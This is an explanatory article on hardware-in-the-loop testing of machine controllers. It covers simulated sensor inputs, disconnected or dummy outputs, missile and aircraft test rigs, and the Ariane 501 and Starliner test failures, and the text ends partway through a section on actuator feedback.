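# Hardware-in-the-loop testing of robot controllers: simulated inputs, disconnected outputs and the limits of containment

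## What a hardware-in-the-loop rig is and what it is meant to contain

Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing checks a machine's control computer without running the machine. Engineers connect the real control computer, loaded with its real software, to a simulator that replaces the motors, brakes, sensors and surroundings. The computer receives simulated sensor signals and sends commands as it would in service, but the commands go to the simulator. Manufacturers test anti-lock brakes, jet-engine electronics, missile guidance, ship positioning and satellites this way. Their reasons are mostly practical. A jet engine costs millions, road tests are hard to repeat exactly, and it is dangerous to stand beside a running engine while someone tests how its electronics handle a failed sensor.

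In control engineering, the *controller* is the computer and software that turn sensor readings into commands for motors, brakes or other actuators. The *plant* is the physical machine and surroundings that the controller acts on. On the test rig, a *plant model* replaces the plant. It is a set of equations that a computer solves repeatedly. For a brake controller, the equations would describe the tyres, suspension, hydraulics and road.

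A rig should keep a wrong command from harming people, equipment or outside systems while the test runs, which is called *containment*. The controller's behavior on the rig should also predict its behavior on the real machine, which is called *transfer*. A good rig provides both, but a rig can easily provide one without the other.

### A robot that has to stop

Suppose a warehouse robot drives down an aisle at 2 m/s. Its controller takes 100 ms to react to an obstacle, and its brakes then slow it at 2 m/s². With speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, the distance it needs is

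v·t + v²/(2a) = 2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 0.2 m + 1.0 m = 1.2 m.

If a pallet appears 1.5 m ahead, the robot stops 30 cm short of it.

Testing how a real vehicle responds to a sudden obstacle can take several people and special equipment. *Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods* (Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes one such test at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The team drove an automated guided vehicle at 0.5, 1 or 2 m/s towards a point about 10 m away. As it approached, one researcher used a long bar to push a cart carrying a 40 cm cylinder into its path. A light beam across the floor signalled when to push, with the vehicle 1 m from the crossing point, close enough that at 1 m/s it would hit the cylinder. A second researcher started the vehicle, and a third ran the cameras and the position-tracking system.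 The team wanted a near-certain collision because the American safety standard for these vehicles contained an exception for objects that appear suddenly inside the stopping distance, and they were gathering evidence to improve its wording.

On a rig the robot's controller sits on a bench with no robot attached. The plant model holds a few numbers: where the simulated robot is, how fast it is going, where the pallet is. Say the model advances in steps of 10 ms. For the first ten steps after the pallet appears the controller is still processing, its output still reads "drive", and the gap shrinks by 2 cm a step, from 1.50 m to 1.30 m. The next cycle goes like this:

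1. The simulated state is a speed of 2.00 m/s and a gap of 1.30 m.
2. The rig works out what the robot's laser scanner would measure from there, packs "1.30 m" into the scanner's message format and sends it down the scanner's cable.
3. The controller reads the message, runs its obstacle routine and switches its output to "brake".
4. The rig picks up that command at the connector where the brake electronics would normally be, logs it with the time, and hands it to the plant model.
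5. The model applies 2 m/s² of deceleration for 10 ms. The speed drops to 1.98 m/s and the gap to 1.28 m, and these numbers start the next cycle.

After a hundred cycles of braking, the speed is zero and the gap is 0.30 m. An engineer can repeat the collision test by setting the pallet at 1.0 m instead. The simulated robot then hits it at about 0.9 m/s, and the rig can repeat this crash all night without anyone having to hold a bar.

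A rig runs in *real time*, which means that the model must compute each 10 ms of simulated motion within 10 ms on the clock. If it takes longer, the simulated warehouse falls behind the controller and the measurements become meaningless. ISTQB's *Automotive Software Tester Syllabus* (2025), the study text of an international body that certifies software testers, uses this requirement to distinguish a HIL bench from a pure simulation. Testers can pause a pure simulation at any time to inspect it, but they cannot pause a HIL bench, because the software is running on real hardware.

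A hardware-in-the-loop rig keeps its simulated world moving while the controller calculates, which is inconvenient but exposes timing faults. Suppose that route planning loads the robot's processor so heavily that its reaction time rises from 100 ms to 250 ms. At 2 m/s, the robot now travels 0.5 m before it brakes, needs 1.5 m in all to stop, and touches a pallet in its path. In a simulation that pauses the world until the software finishes each calculation, the extra 150 ms adds no distance, so the test misses the fault.

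### Closed and open loops

The cycle above is a *closed loop*, in which the controller's commands change what it senses next. In an *open loop*, the tester fixes the inputs in advance and the outputs do not affect them. Open-loop tests are simpler to build and are enough for some devices. ISTQB gives the examples of car lights and switches, where a test only needs to check that a given input produces a given output.

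Recorded sensor data is poorly suited to testing a robot's braking because the readings don't respond to the controller's commands. If a scanner recording comes from a run in which the robot stopped correctly, the recorded gap shrinks to 30 cm and stays there, even if the controller being tested never brakes. The test then looks like a success unless somebody checks the command log. If the controller brakes a little earlier than the recorded one did, the readings no longer match its own speed.

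Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that testers in their own industry often play pre-recorded data into a spacecraft's flight computer. This confirms that the code runs on the hardware but doesn't show how the software's decisions would move the spacecraft over time, which is most of what one would want to know about a controller that makes its own decisions.

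### Containment without transfer, and the reverse

The deceleration of 2 m/s² in the warehouse example is a value someone entered in the plant model. If the real robot manages only 1 m/s² on a dusty floor, it needs 0.2 m + 2.0 m = 2.2 m to stop, so it reaches the pallet at 1.5 m still moving at about 1.2 m/s. The rig test was perfectly contained, since it harmed nobody, but it wrongly predicted that the robot would stop in time.

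This kind of error can arise in ordinary circumstances. The vehicle that Bostelman and colleagues used had no mechanical brake, so it coasted when its safety sensor triggered an emergency stop. In those runs it always came to rest beyond the line that the test object had crossed. A plant model with a brake would have misrepresented this vehicle.

Sensors cause subtler problems. In the same laboratory, the vehicle kept stopping and starting as it drove towards a shiny flat plate, because spikes in the laser data made the plate appear much closer than it was. Manufacturers knew of the effect and attributed it to bright reflections blinding the sensor. A rig that sends the controller a clean reading of "1.30 m" on every cycle will never reproduce this behaviour. Engineers can add the spikes to the model, but generally only after someone has seen them with a real sensor.

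A rig can also fail in the opposite way, by predicting the controller's behavior accurately but not isolating its outputs from the physical world. For example, a technician might set up the rig but forget to unplug the cable to the drive motors of a real robot parked next to the bench. The simulator reports an empty aisle, the controller commands 2 m/s, and the robot drives into the laboratory wall. The prediction was accurate, because the robot would have done the same in an empty aisle. Engineers usually isolate the outputs by using command channels that the rig records but that cannot move anything.

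Containment and transfer therefore require different evidence. An engineer checks containment by tracing where every output goes, and could do most of this with the controller switched off. Checking transfer requires comparing the rig's results with the real machine's behaviour, at least some of the time.

### From model to machine in steps

Real parts improve a rig's predictions but, unlike simulated parts, they can move, burn or break, so developers tend to introduce them gradually. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025) lists the usual levels for computer-controlled machines as model, software, processor and hardware in the loop.

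In model-in-the-loop testing, even the controller is a model, a diagram or set of equations that runs on a desktop computer. These tests catch design mistakes. If the robot's rule is "brake when an obstacle is 1.0 m away", a few seconds of simulation show that it is wrong before anyone writes production code. The calculations use floating-point numbers, which keep many digits, and the results serve as a reference for later stages.

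Software in the loop (SIL) replaces the controller model with the production code, still on an ordinary computer. ISTQB names number formats as a typical source of problems, since compiled code for car electronics mostly uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits. If the designers chose to brake at 1.25 m to leave a 5 cm margin, but the code stores distances in whole decimetres, the threshold becomes 1.2 m and the margin is lost. Running the same test on the model and the code and comparing their outputs reveals the error.

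Processor-in-the-loop (PIL) testing runs the code on the kind of chip that the machine will carry, where a reaction time of 100 ms can turn into 250 ms. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes a PIL test for the VISORS space mission that used a 32-bit ARM processor representative of the flight computer, with a laptop relaying messages between spacecraft. Once the developers had written a program to host the flight software on that processor, they had a full mission simulation running the same day. They took this as a sign that good simulation spares developers from trying every change on hardware. They also held that hardware tests are still needed to validate the simulation, and that the simulation must be improved whenever those tests reveal a defect it missed.

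The HIL stage adds the controller's electrical surroundings to the test. The bench that ISTQB describes has an adjustable power supply, a real-time computer for the plant model, electronics that shape the signals, a simulation of the other devices on the data network, some real, unmodelled parts, and a unit that deliberately breaks or shorts wires to test the controller's response. This stage reveals faults between hardware and software, such as a brake message in the wrong format or a controller that restarts when the voltage dips. The tester can watch and change only the signals at the connectors and in the network messages, whereas in a model every signal is accessible. According to the ISTQB syllabus, accessing signals at the wrong point can make the results useless.

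*SimPRIVE* (2025) presents a framework in which a physical robot moves around while interacting with a virtual environment, following what the car industry calls vehicle-in-the-loop testing. The wheels, brakes and floor are real, but a pallet can be simulated. Containment is weaker than in a rig where nothing moves, because the robot can still run over someone's foot even though it cannot damage a simulated pallet.

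In tethered or supervised trials the obstacles are real too, and a rope, a fence or a person with a stop button contains the robot in place of the disconnected outputs. ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), a British test procedure for farm robots, for example, requires the robot to pass detection tests before it may drive, including one in which it stands still while a person moves in front of it. The robot then drives at about 0.5 to 1.0 m/s towards trolleys, cardboard boxes and human dummies, with at least five repeats of each trial. To pass, it must react within 0.5 s and keep at least 300 mm clear. The warehouse robot's 30 cm would just meet the clearance requirement. At 2 m/s, though, about twice the test's top speed, it would need 2.0 m to stop if it took the full 0.5 s to react, and would hit the pallet.

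### A satellite that went through most of the steps

Hobbs and colleagues followed this kind of sequence with a neural network that steers a small satellite. The network had learned by trial and error in simulation to keep a sensor pointed in a chosen direction while holding it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. They write that space operators don't trust such systems because the systems have had too little testing, and that this lack of trust limits further testing.

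Their plan had five stages: simulation, PIL, HIL, "robotic emulation" (in which robot arms or near-frictionless platforms physically copy the satellite's motion) and flight. They skipped emulation, mainly because it is chiefly used to test cameras and other sensing, which the experiment did not involve. Before launch they ran thousands of simulations with textbook physics, ten PIL tests and eight HIL tests, and the network then steered a real satellite in orbit. They did not inject faults on the HIL rig or measure the force that the actuators really produced, so the ground tests cover only a satellite on which everything works. The paper lists both as possible extensions.

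The rig in the paper also shows that a test can be contained without disconnecting every output. The flight processor sends its commands to a real attitude control board, which drives real reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite. The simulation then computes how the satellite would have moved. Wheels spinning on a bench can do little damage, and using real ones lets the test include their actual behaviour.

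The staged approach helped find mistakes while the system was still on the ground. Processor-in-the-loop (PIL) testing showed that the network was issuing commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, and it exposed an error in how the software calculated the pointing commands.

The evidence that test results transfer to flight is good but limited. The simulated and real satellites typically agreed to within 5 degrees, with the largest differences while the satellite settled after big turns. The paper concludes that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. But the team made these comparisons after the flight, starting the simulations from the satellite's actual initial position and motion, which is a fair check of the physics but easier than a forecast. The paper calls exact prediction nearly impossible because nobody knows the starting state precisely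 enough days or weeks ahead, and says that tests before a flight mainly give trends and expected bounds. The plain textbook simulation also matched the flight closely, so for this satellite the more expensive stages seem to have been worth having more for the bugs they caught than for any gain in accuracy.

### How common each kind of test is

Published research on robot testing covers simulation more often than real-world testing. In *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) sorted 247 papers on robot testing by topic. They counted 43 on simulation-based testing, 13 on real-world testing and 41 on field-based testing, which runs in the robot's working environment or uses data from it. Only seven papers covered whether components work together, and three covered single units of code. In *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing*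 (2020), almost 85% of the developers surveyed had used simulation for testing.

The number of robot developers who use HIL rigs is harder to establish. Chur and colleagues divide test environments into simulated and real, but a HIL rig is partly both. They list one HIL study of self-driving electric vehicles among their simulation papers, and there may well be others under that heading. Their counts also measure what researchers publish, which may differ a good deal from what companies do on their own benches. Chur and colleagues call for "hybrid" strategies that combine simulation with field testing, because simulators still model friction, wear and sensor error poorly, while field tests are slow, expensive and hard to repeat.

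## Simulated sensor inputs: from missile benches to the Ariane 5 failure of 1996

Simulating sensor input for the warehouse robot's controller is easy, because its scanner sends distance as a number and a rig can send a different number down the same cable. A heat-seeking missile is harder to test this way. Its seeker, the sensor assembly in the nose, views the target through real optics, and the target appears larger as the missile approaches, while the missile pitches and rolls. The extra work was worthwhile because a flight test destroys the missile. An engineer at GTRI, the applied research arm of the Georgia Institute of Technology, said that thousands of laboratory runs cost less than one live test.

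Missile engineers settled on two methods. In *sensor stimulation* they put an artificial scene in front of the real sensor. In *signal injection* they leave out the front of the sensor and feed an artificial signal into the electronics behind it. *A Case Study of Innovation through the Implementation of a Common Architecture*, an article from the US defence information centre CSIAC, likens stimulation to wearing virtual-reality goggles and injection to sending a signal straight into the optic nerve.

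### Turning the missile and projecting the target

To stimulate a seeker, engineers usually mount it on a *flight motion simulator*, a table with nested frames that turn about different axes. A computer calculates how the missile would respond to its own steering commands and turns the table to match. *History of flight motion simulators used for hardware-in-the-loop testing of missile systems* (Carter and Willis, 1998) mentions systems with up to nine axes for infrared seekers, and large rigs that move the target for radar seekers.

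The US missile-defence programme set up a laboratory for this work at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in 1986. In each cycle, the simulation computer works out where the missile and the target are. A graphics computer draws the target as it would look in infrared from the missile's position, and a projector displays the picture on a grid of 512 × 512 tiny resistors, each glowing according to the current through it. Lenses make the light appear to come from very far away, where the seeker focuses. Meanwhile, the table turns the missile to its calculated orientation, so its gyroscopes sense a real rotation. The missile's steering command then feeds back into the simulation, as the brake command did for the warehouse robot.

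No single table reproduces all of a missile's motion. Ewing's 2010 account of the Eglin laboratory, *The Advanced Guided Weapon Testbed (AGWT)*, lists three. The first, from 1988, could follow movements of up to 60 cycles a second, but originally only within 10 degrees either way. A larger one, delivered in 2001, takes heavier missiles, turns much further and can carry a projector on its outer frame, but reaches only 35 cycles a second. The laboratory was then installing a third that could imitate vibration at up to 1,000 cycles a second, over a range of about one degree.

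The projectors had flaws that a seeker could react to. Ewing writes that resistors given the same voltage may differ in brightness by 10 to 20%, which careful calibration reduces to a percent or two. *HWIL*, an earlier article from SPIE, the international society for optical engineering, reports that the arrays showed 120 pictures a second but did not change every pixel at once. A seeker that captured an image during a change could see half the target at its old size and half at its new size. The graphics computers, designed for human eyes, also introduced errors. They sampled each pixel at four points, which could make the calculated intensity wrong by several times the true value. The laboratory reduced the error to below 1% by sampling 64 points. If a missile swerves on a rig like this, the engineer has to find out whether the guidance or the projector caused it.

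The table also doesn't reproduce the force of air on the fins. Carter and Willis describe *aeroload simulators*, which engineers use to study how a missile's control surfaces respond under that kind of load.

None of this equipment can reproduce long forward acceleration, because the bench would have to travel with the missile. A table can turn the gyroscopes, which sense rotation, but the rig has to simulate the accelerometer readings.

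### Iron birds

Aircraft engineers had a similar difficulty with hydraulics. The pumps, valves and actuators that move a rudder have delays and friction that are hard to describe with equations, so engineers built *iron birds*, ground rigs that combine an aircraft's real control equipment with a computer simulation of flight.

*Black Magic and Gremlins* (Waltman, 2000) describes the iron bird for the X-15, an American rocket plane whose NASA simulator Waltman helped to program. The iron bird was a replica built by the manufacturer, North American Aviation, with the complete cockpit, real hydraulics, and weighted beams in place of the rudder, elevator and ailerons. The beams reproduced the mass of these control surfaces but not the force of the air on them. Analogue computers, which represent speeds and angles as voltages, solved the equations of flight. The programmers set them up by plugging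 in cables, at least 500 on each of the three main machines, and spent a good deal of time looking for loose ones.

Engineers could connect real flight equipment to the rig and use it as they would in the aircraft. They did this with the X-15's adaptive controller after first simulating it. In a 1965 report quoted by Waltman, Lawrence Taylor and Elmer Adkins wrote that the simulator had let the team find and correct the controller's problems before the flight version existed.

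Its other predictions depended on the figures in the flight equations, which the team first took from wind tunnels and theory and then corrected as flight data came in. The X-15 pilot Milt Thompson reported in 1964 that the simulator had not predicted every problem, particularly where its aerodynamics, control system or cockpit differed from the aircraft's. The cockpit also didn't move, and Thompson had practised in a relaxed position with his head forward. On his first flight, the engine forced his head back so hard that he couldn't turn his helmet to scan the instruments as he had rehearsed. Bob Kempel, an engineer on a later aircraft programme at the same centre, told Waltman that they had found it far better to give pilots no impression than a wrong one.

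NASA later made an iron bird from a retired Navy F-8 fighter for its research on fly-by-wire, in which electrical signals replace the mechanical links between the pilot's stick and the actuators. According to NASA's *F-8 Digital Fly-By-Wire (DFBW) Iron Bird Simulator Cockpit*, the hydraulic pressure and electricity came from ground supplies but entered at the same points as the engine-driven supplies in the aircraft. Everything downstream of those points could therefore be real.

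### Injecting the signal behind the sensor

Signal injection needs neither the table nor the projector. The rig keeps the missile's real guidance and tracking electronics but leaves out the optics, detector and gyroscopes, and a computer calculates the signals those parts would have produced. This saves a lot of equipment, but the computer has to simulate the optics and moving parts quickly.

CSIAC's example is a seeker with a single detector behind a *reticle*, a patterned mask that blocks some of the incoming light. Depending on where the target is, its light passes through the mask in a different pattern, and the electronics use this to track it. To inject the signal, the rig has to calculate how much light gets through at each instant:

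s(t) = Σ Eᵢ(t) · mᵢ(t)

Here Eᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the simulated scene and mᵢ is the fraction of light the mask lets through at that pixel. According to CSIAC, the time available for each step is 10 to 50 microseconds, depending on the missile. At 10 microseconds, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels would need about 26 billion multiplications a second.

A projector running at 120 pictures a second has about 8 milliseconds for each, several hundred times as long. It only has to supply the picture, because the seeker's own optics and detector turn it into a signal.

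Injection misses faults in front of the connector, such as a dirty window, a detector dazzled by the target or a gyroscope that sticks. It can also require taking the equipment apart. *Dual-mode infrared and radar hardware-in-the-loop test assets* (O'Bannon and Gearhart, 1996) describes how a Johns Hopkins laboratory worked around a similar problem with missiles that have both infrared and radar seekers. In one arrangement, long electrical connections join the seekers to the guidance computer, which gives developers flexibility. In the other, a single facility produces both the infrared and radar scenes, so the guidance section can stay in one piece. The second arrangement is more useful for finding faults in how the parts work together.

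### Cameras, lidar and radar

Engineers who test cars and robots face the same choice. With a camera, they can send computed images to the processor in place of the image sensor's output, or put a screen in front of the lens. A screen includes the real lens, image sensor and exposure control in the test, but it has the same problems as the projector. It may refresh during an exposure, and a wide-angle lens captures what is beyond the screen's edges. For seekers with a wide field of view, the Eglin laboratory was installing a 4-metre dome with ten projectors that together cover 220 degrees horizontally and 135 degrees vertically.

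Brightness is harder to fix. According to SPIE, the resistor arrays have a contrast of more than 1,000 to 1, but the laboratory needed separate steerable lasers, with a contrast of up to 50,000 to 1, to imitate very hot objects such as flares. An ordinary screen is likewise too dim to imitate a low sun or oncoming headlights, so a good result in front of one is weak evidence that the controller can handle glare. Injected images avoid the screen's defects, but the test then depends on how realistic the rendering is. The same is true of tests of learned robot policies on simulated camera images.

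A lidar, the type of laser scanner on the warehouse robot, commonly measures distance by timing a pulse of light to an object and back. For a distance d and the speed of light c, the delay is

t = 2d/c.

The pallet at 1.30 m returns the pulse after about 8.7 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm. To stimulate a real lidar, a rig has to return flashes timed this precisely in every direction the lidar measures. Ewing reports that the Eglin laboratory had already injected synthetic images into a laser-radar seeker, but was still researching a projector with 256 × 256 points. An earlier projector had eight channels, and expanding that design to more than 65,000 would have required a new building for the electronics.

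Injecting already computed distances is much easier, since the rig only has to keep up with the scanner's messages, which come every 10 ms in the warehouse example. But this bypasses the part of the scanner that misread the shiny plate in the tests by Bostelman and colleagues.

Radar also times echoes, but a rig can pick up the outgoing radio wave, delay it electronically and send it back, with a small change in frequency to imitate the target's speed. The echo must still come from the right direction, so some missile laboratories move the transmitter.

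Many of these sensors now contain a processor that cleans up the measurements or reports detected objects, such as "pedestrian, 12 m". If a test rig injects this processed output directly, the sensor's own software never runs. Ariane 5's engineers left a sensor's software out of their simulation tests in much the same way.

### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number too big for the format the software tried to store it in.

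The rocket had two identical inertial reference systems, which the Board calls SRIs after their French name. Each had gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer, which calculated the rocket's orientation and velocity and sent them to the main on-board computer. The main computer steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. One SRI was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup.

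The error arose in a routine that had no use after lift-off. Before a launch, it aligned the SRI by finding which way was down and which way was north, on the assumption that the rocket was standing still. On the older Ariane 4, the routine kept running for 50 seconds after the SRI entered flight mode, so that the crew could restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The routine therefore ran for about 40 seconds of the flight.

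The routine calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

Horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4. If the bias grew steadily and reached 8,000 after 40 seconds on Ariane 4 (an invented figure), it would grow by 1,000 a second on Ariane 5 and pass 32,767 after about 33 seconds. On the real flight, the conversion failed about 30 seconds after lift-off.

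Engineers had looked for conversions that might fail like this and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, to keep the SRI computer's workload below 80% and because they believed that these three values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data.

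The conversion error need not have destroyed the rocket, but the specification required the SRI's processor to shut down after any error of this kind. Shutting down is sensible after a random hardware fault, because the backup can take over. But the backup was running the same software on the same flight, and it had shut down about 0.05 seconds before the active unit. The active SRI then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the boosters came off under the aerodynamic load, and the self-destruct system fired.

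### Why the rig had no real SRI

The Ariane programme had a facility for simulating complete flights in a closed loop, with many pieces of real equipment connected. Engineers used it to simulate normal trajectories, disturbed trajectories, and equipment failures with the expected recovery. But they simulated the SRIs with specially written software modules, and connected a real SRI only in some open-loop tests, which the Board understood to be checks of the wiring and basic communication.

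The SRI had also gone through rigorous tests on its own, in conditions harsher than Ariane 5 was expected to produce, but none of these tests included Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the SRI's specification, so its supplier did not have to test against it.

Engineers could have put the SRI in the closed loop in two ways. Both would have injected the accelerometer signals through a test connector, since no bench can reproduce a launcher's acceleration. In one method, a three-axis table would have turned the SRI so that its gyroscopes sensed real rotation. In the other, the rig would have injected the gyroscope signals too, which would have been cheaper but more dependent on the accuracy of the simulation. Either method would have run all of the SRI's software and much of its electronics.

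The project chose method B at first, then decided in 1992 to leave the real SRIs out. The Board lists four reasons:

- The SRIs should already count as fully qualified from their own tests.
- The main computer needs very precise SRI measurements to navigate well, and the facility's electronics could not produce test signals of that precision.
- Engineers can simulate an SRI's failure modes only with a model, not with the real equipment.
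- The SRI works in steps of 1 ms and the facility's simulation in steps of 6 ms, which complicates the connection and may make the signals less precise still.

The Board considered these arguments technically valid, but objected that a system test should also show whether all the equipment works together in the particular application, and that earlier qualification or use on Ariane 4 could not establish this for the SRI. It would have accepted a less accurate simulation to have the SRI in the loop, since engineers could demonstrate the precision of the guidance separately, by analysis and computer simulation. Slightly noisy signals would presumably still have triggered the overflow, because horizontal velocity built up five times faster than on Ariane 4.

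Recommendation R2 calls for a test facility with "as much real equipment as technically feasible", realistic input data, complete closed-loop tests of the system, and complete simulations before every mission. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to follow all the recommendations, using real equipment wherever possible and simulating real trajectories on the SRI's electronics.

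The Board was more confident about a cheaper test of the SRI alone, using a turntable and simulated acceleration signals from the predicted flight. It wrote that this test *would* have exposed the failure, whereas including the SRI in the full system test *could* have done so.

### Does a model fail only in foreseen ways?

Ariane 501 shows that a part replaced by its model can fail only in the ways the modeller foresaw. ESA notes that the SRI simulations did not account for the alignment routine, so they had no horizontal bias to overflow. The closed-loop tests included equipment failures, but according to the Board, the programme treated failures as random hardware faults, which a backup can handle. Simulating such a fault would not reveal that both units might stop together.

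The lesson is less convincing for models that run the real code. After the accident, investigators ran the SRI's software on a computer with a simulated environment and the trajectory from the actual flight, and reproduced the chain of events that led both units to fail. Nobody had to write the overflow into the simulation, because it was already in the software. The test that Ariane 5 lacked could therefore have been a software-in-the-loop test, with no SRI hardware.

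A real SRI would also not have been enough without the right input. The same type of unit flew on Ariane 4 without this failure because the rocket's horizontal velocity never got high enough in the first 40 seconds. A rig with two real SRIs and an Ariane 4 trajectory would probably have shown no fault. Recommendation R10, to include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, is therefore at least as important as R2 for this fault.

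The third reason from 1992 also has some merit, because engineers can make a model fail at any moment they choose, which is much harder to do with a healthy SRI.

### Starliner, 2019

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for taking astronauts to the International Space Station, launched on its first orbital flight, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. Its software had two serious faults that ground tests had missed, one because a test ended too early and the other because of a faulty emulator, a simulated stand-in for a piece of equipment.

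The first fault concerned a clock that should have started at lift-off. The software used this clock to decide when Starliner should fire its engines to reach a stable orbit, about half an hour into the flight. According to four NASA flight directors (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2020, *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft*), a software error had started the clock about 11 hours before launch, so the software calculated that the time for the burn had already passed. Controllers commanded a burn from the ground, but by then the capsule had used too much propellant to reach the station, and it landed two days after launch.

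Boeing had tested the capsule's electronics with those of the rocket. According to Aerospace America, it sent real avionics boxes, loaded with Starliner's flight software, to the rocket maker's laboratory in Denver. But the joint simulations stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket, before the fault took effect, so using real hardware did not expose it. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said that a few more minutes would have revealed the error. Boeing had divided the mission into separate tests because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours.

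Engineers found the second fault during the flight, when they searched the rest of the software because of the clock problem. Starliner sheds its service module, which contains its main propulsion, before re-entry. The module's thruster controller needed one "jet map", a description of its thrusters and valves, for the whole spacecraft and another for the module flying alone, but it had only the map for the whole spacecraft. The module could have struck the capsule after separation. Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software* quotes a member of NASA's safety panel who saw "the potential for catastrophic spacecraft failure".

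Mulholland said that Boeing had run the qualification test for this software with an emulator because the real thruster controller was in New Mexico for engine firings. The emulator also lacked the correct jet map, so the test did not expose the mistake. By the time of the flight, the real controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers repeated the separation sequence on it, identified the problem and sent a correction to the spacecraft before the re-entry burn.

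This account of the tests comes from Boeing, but the joint review by NASA and Boeing is consistent with it. The corrective actions NASA listed included better end-to-end testing, with emulators similar enough to the flight system to uncover problems. Quartz quoted a NASA statement that testing had failed to identify the defects "despite their detectability". The review ended in July 2020 with 80 recommendations. According to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), 21 of them concerned testing and ground simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight.

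Starliner also had trouble with its radio link, 37 times in two days by Mulholland's count, and this delayed the commands for the emergency burn. The reviewers identified radio interference as the cause. A longer laboratory test with the real thruster controller would have missed this problem unless it had also simulated the interference.

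## Outputs that are logged but move nothing: from engine-controller benches to robot software

A rig for testing car electronics has to do more than simulate the sensor signals and read the controllers' commands, because the controllers check whether those commands have had an effect. If an engineer just unplugs the actuators, the controllers detect that they are missing and change their behaviour.

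Car makers met this problem in the 1990s, as they took up HIL testing for engines, gearboxes and brakes. Hanselmann wrote in *Hardware-in-the Loop Simulation as a Standard Approach* (1993) that the method "may become a standard tool" for developing car components, because suitable computers had become cheap and the software easy to use. He had a commercial interest in this prediction as the founder of dSPACE, a German company that sells HIL rigs, but manufacturers were building rigs too. *Modeling and Real-Time Simulation of Diesel Engines for Control Design* (Isermann, Sinsel and Schaffnit, 1998) describes one that Daimler-Benz and Darmstadt University of Technology were developing for the engine electronics of Mercedes trucks. It simulated the diesel engine, turbocharger and vehicle, and was meant to reduce the need for test drives and expensive runs on a dynamometer, a machine that puts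 a running engine under load.

### Loads that draw current and move nothing

*DSP-Based Automotive Sensor Signal Generation for Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Hanselmann, 1994) describes the same closed loop for cars as in the warehouse example, in which the simulation reads the outputs meant for the actuators. The difficulty is that many of these outputs are currents that power the actuators. Suppose the warehouse robot's brake has a valve with a 6 Ω coil on a 12 V supply. When the controller commands braking, 12 / 6 = 2 A flows through the coil, and the controller measures this current. No current means a broken wire, and far too much means a short circuit.

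If the engineer leaves the valve off the bench, the controller measures 0 A and records a broken wire. It then enters a *fallback mode*, a restricted way of working that designers provide for faults. Say the robot may drive at only 0.3 m/s until someone repairs the brake. At that speed it needs

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3²/(2 × 2) = 0.03 m + 0.02 m = 0.05 m

to stop. It now stops well short of the pallet in every run, and the engineer learns nothing about braking from 2 m/s. Engine controllers have similar modes that limit the engine's power. A test of the engine at full load would then never reach full load, and unless the engineer reads the controller's fault memory after the run, the result may look fine.

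The usual remedy is a *dummy load*, a part that draws the right current without moving anything. A 6 Ω resistor would draw 2 A and turn 24 W into heat. *Testing AOCS or ESP*, a dSPACE paper by Haupt, Plöger and colleagues that compares rigs for cars and satellites, explains why a plain resistor may not be enough. A controller's diagnostics check for "correct dynamic behavior" as well as short circuits and broken wires.

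A coil resists changes in current, so after the controller switches it on, the current rises gradually:

i(t) = (V/R) · (1 − e^(−tR/L))

Here V is the supply voltage, R is the resistance and L is the inductance, which measures how strongly the coil resists changes in current. With 12 V, 6 Ω and 12 millihenries, the current reaches about 1.3 A after 2 ms and approaches 2 A over the next few milliseconds. In a resistor, it reaches 2 A almost at once. A controller that measures the current after 2 ms could distinguish the coil from a resistor.

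Replacing the resistor with a matching coil fixes this, but a coil alone doesn't reproduce the effect of a valve's moving plunger. As the plunger moves, it induces a voltage that causes a small dip in the current, and some controllers use the dip to confirm the movement. For these controllers, the engineer can put a real valve on the bench, which is harmless without pressurised fluid behind it, or use an electronic load that draws whatever current the plant model calculates.

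Some outputs never reach a connector. Haupt and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Its controller activates brake valves internally, so the rig needs a special detector to measure when it does.

### Reporting that the actuator has moved

A correct current shows only that the actuator is connected. For many actuators the controller also reads a sensor that measures the resulting movement.

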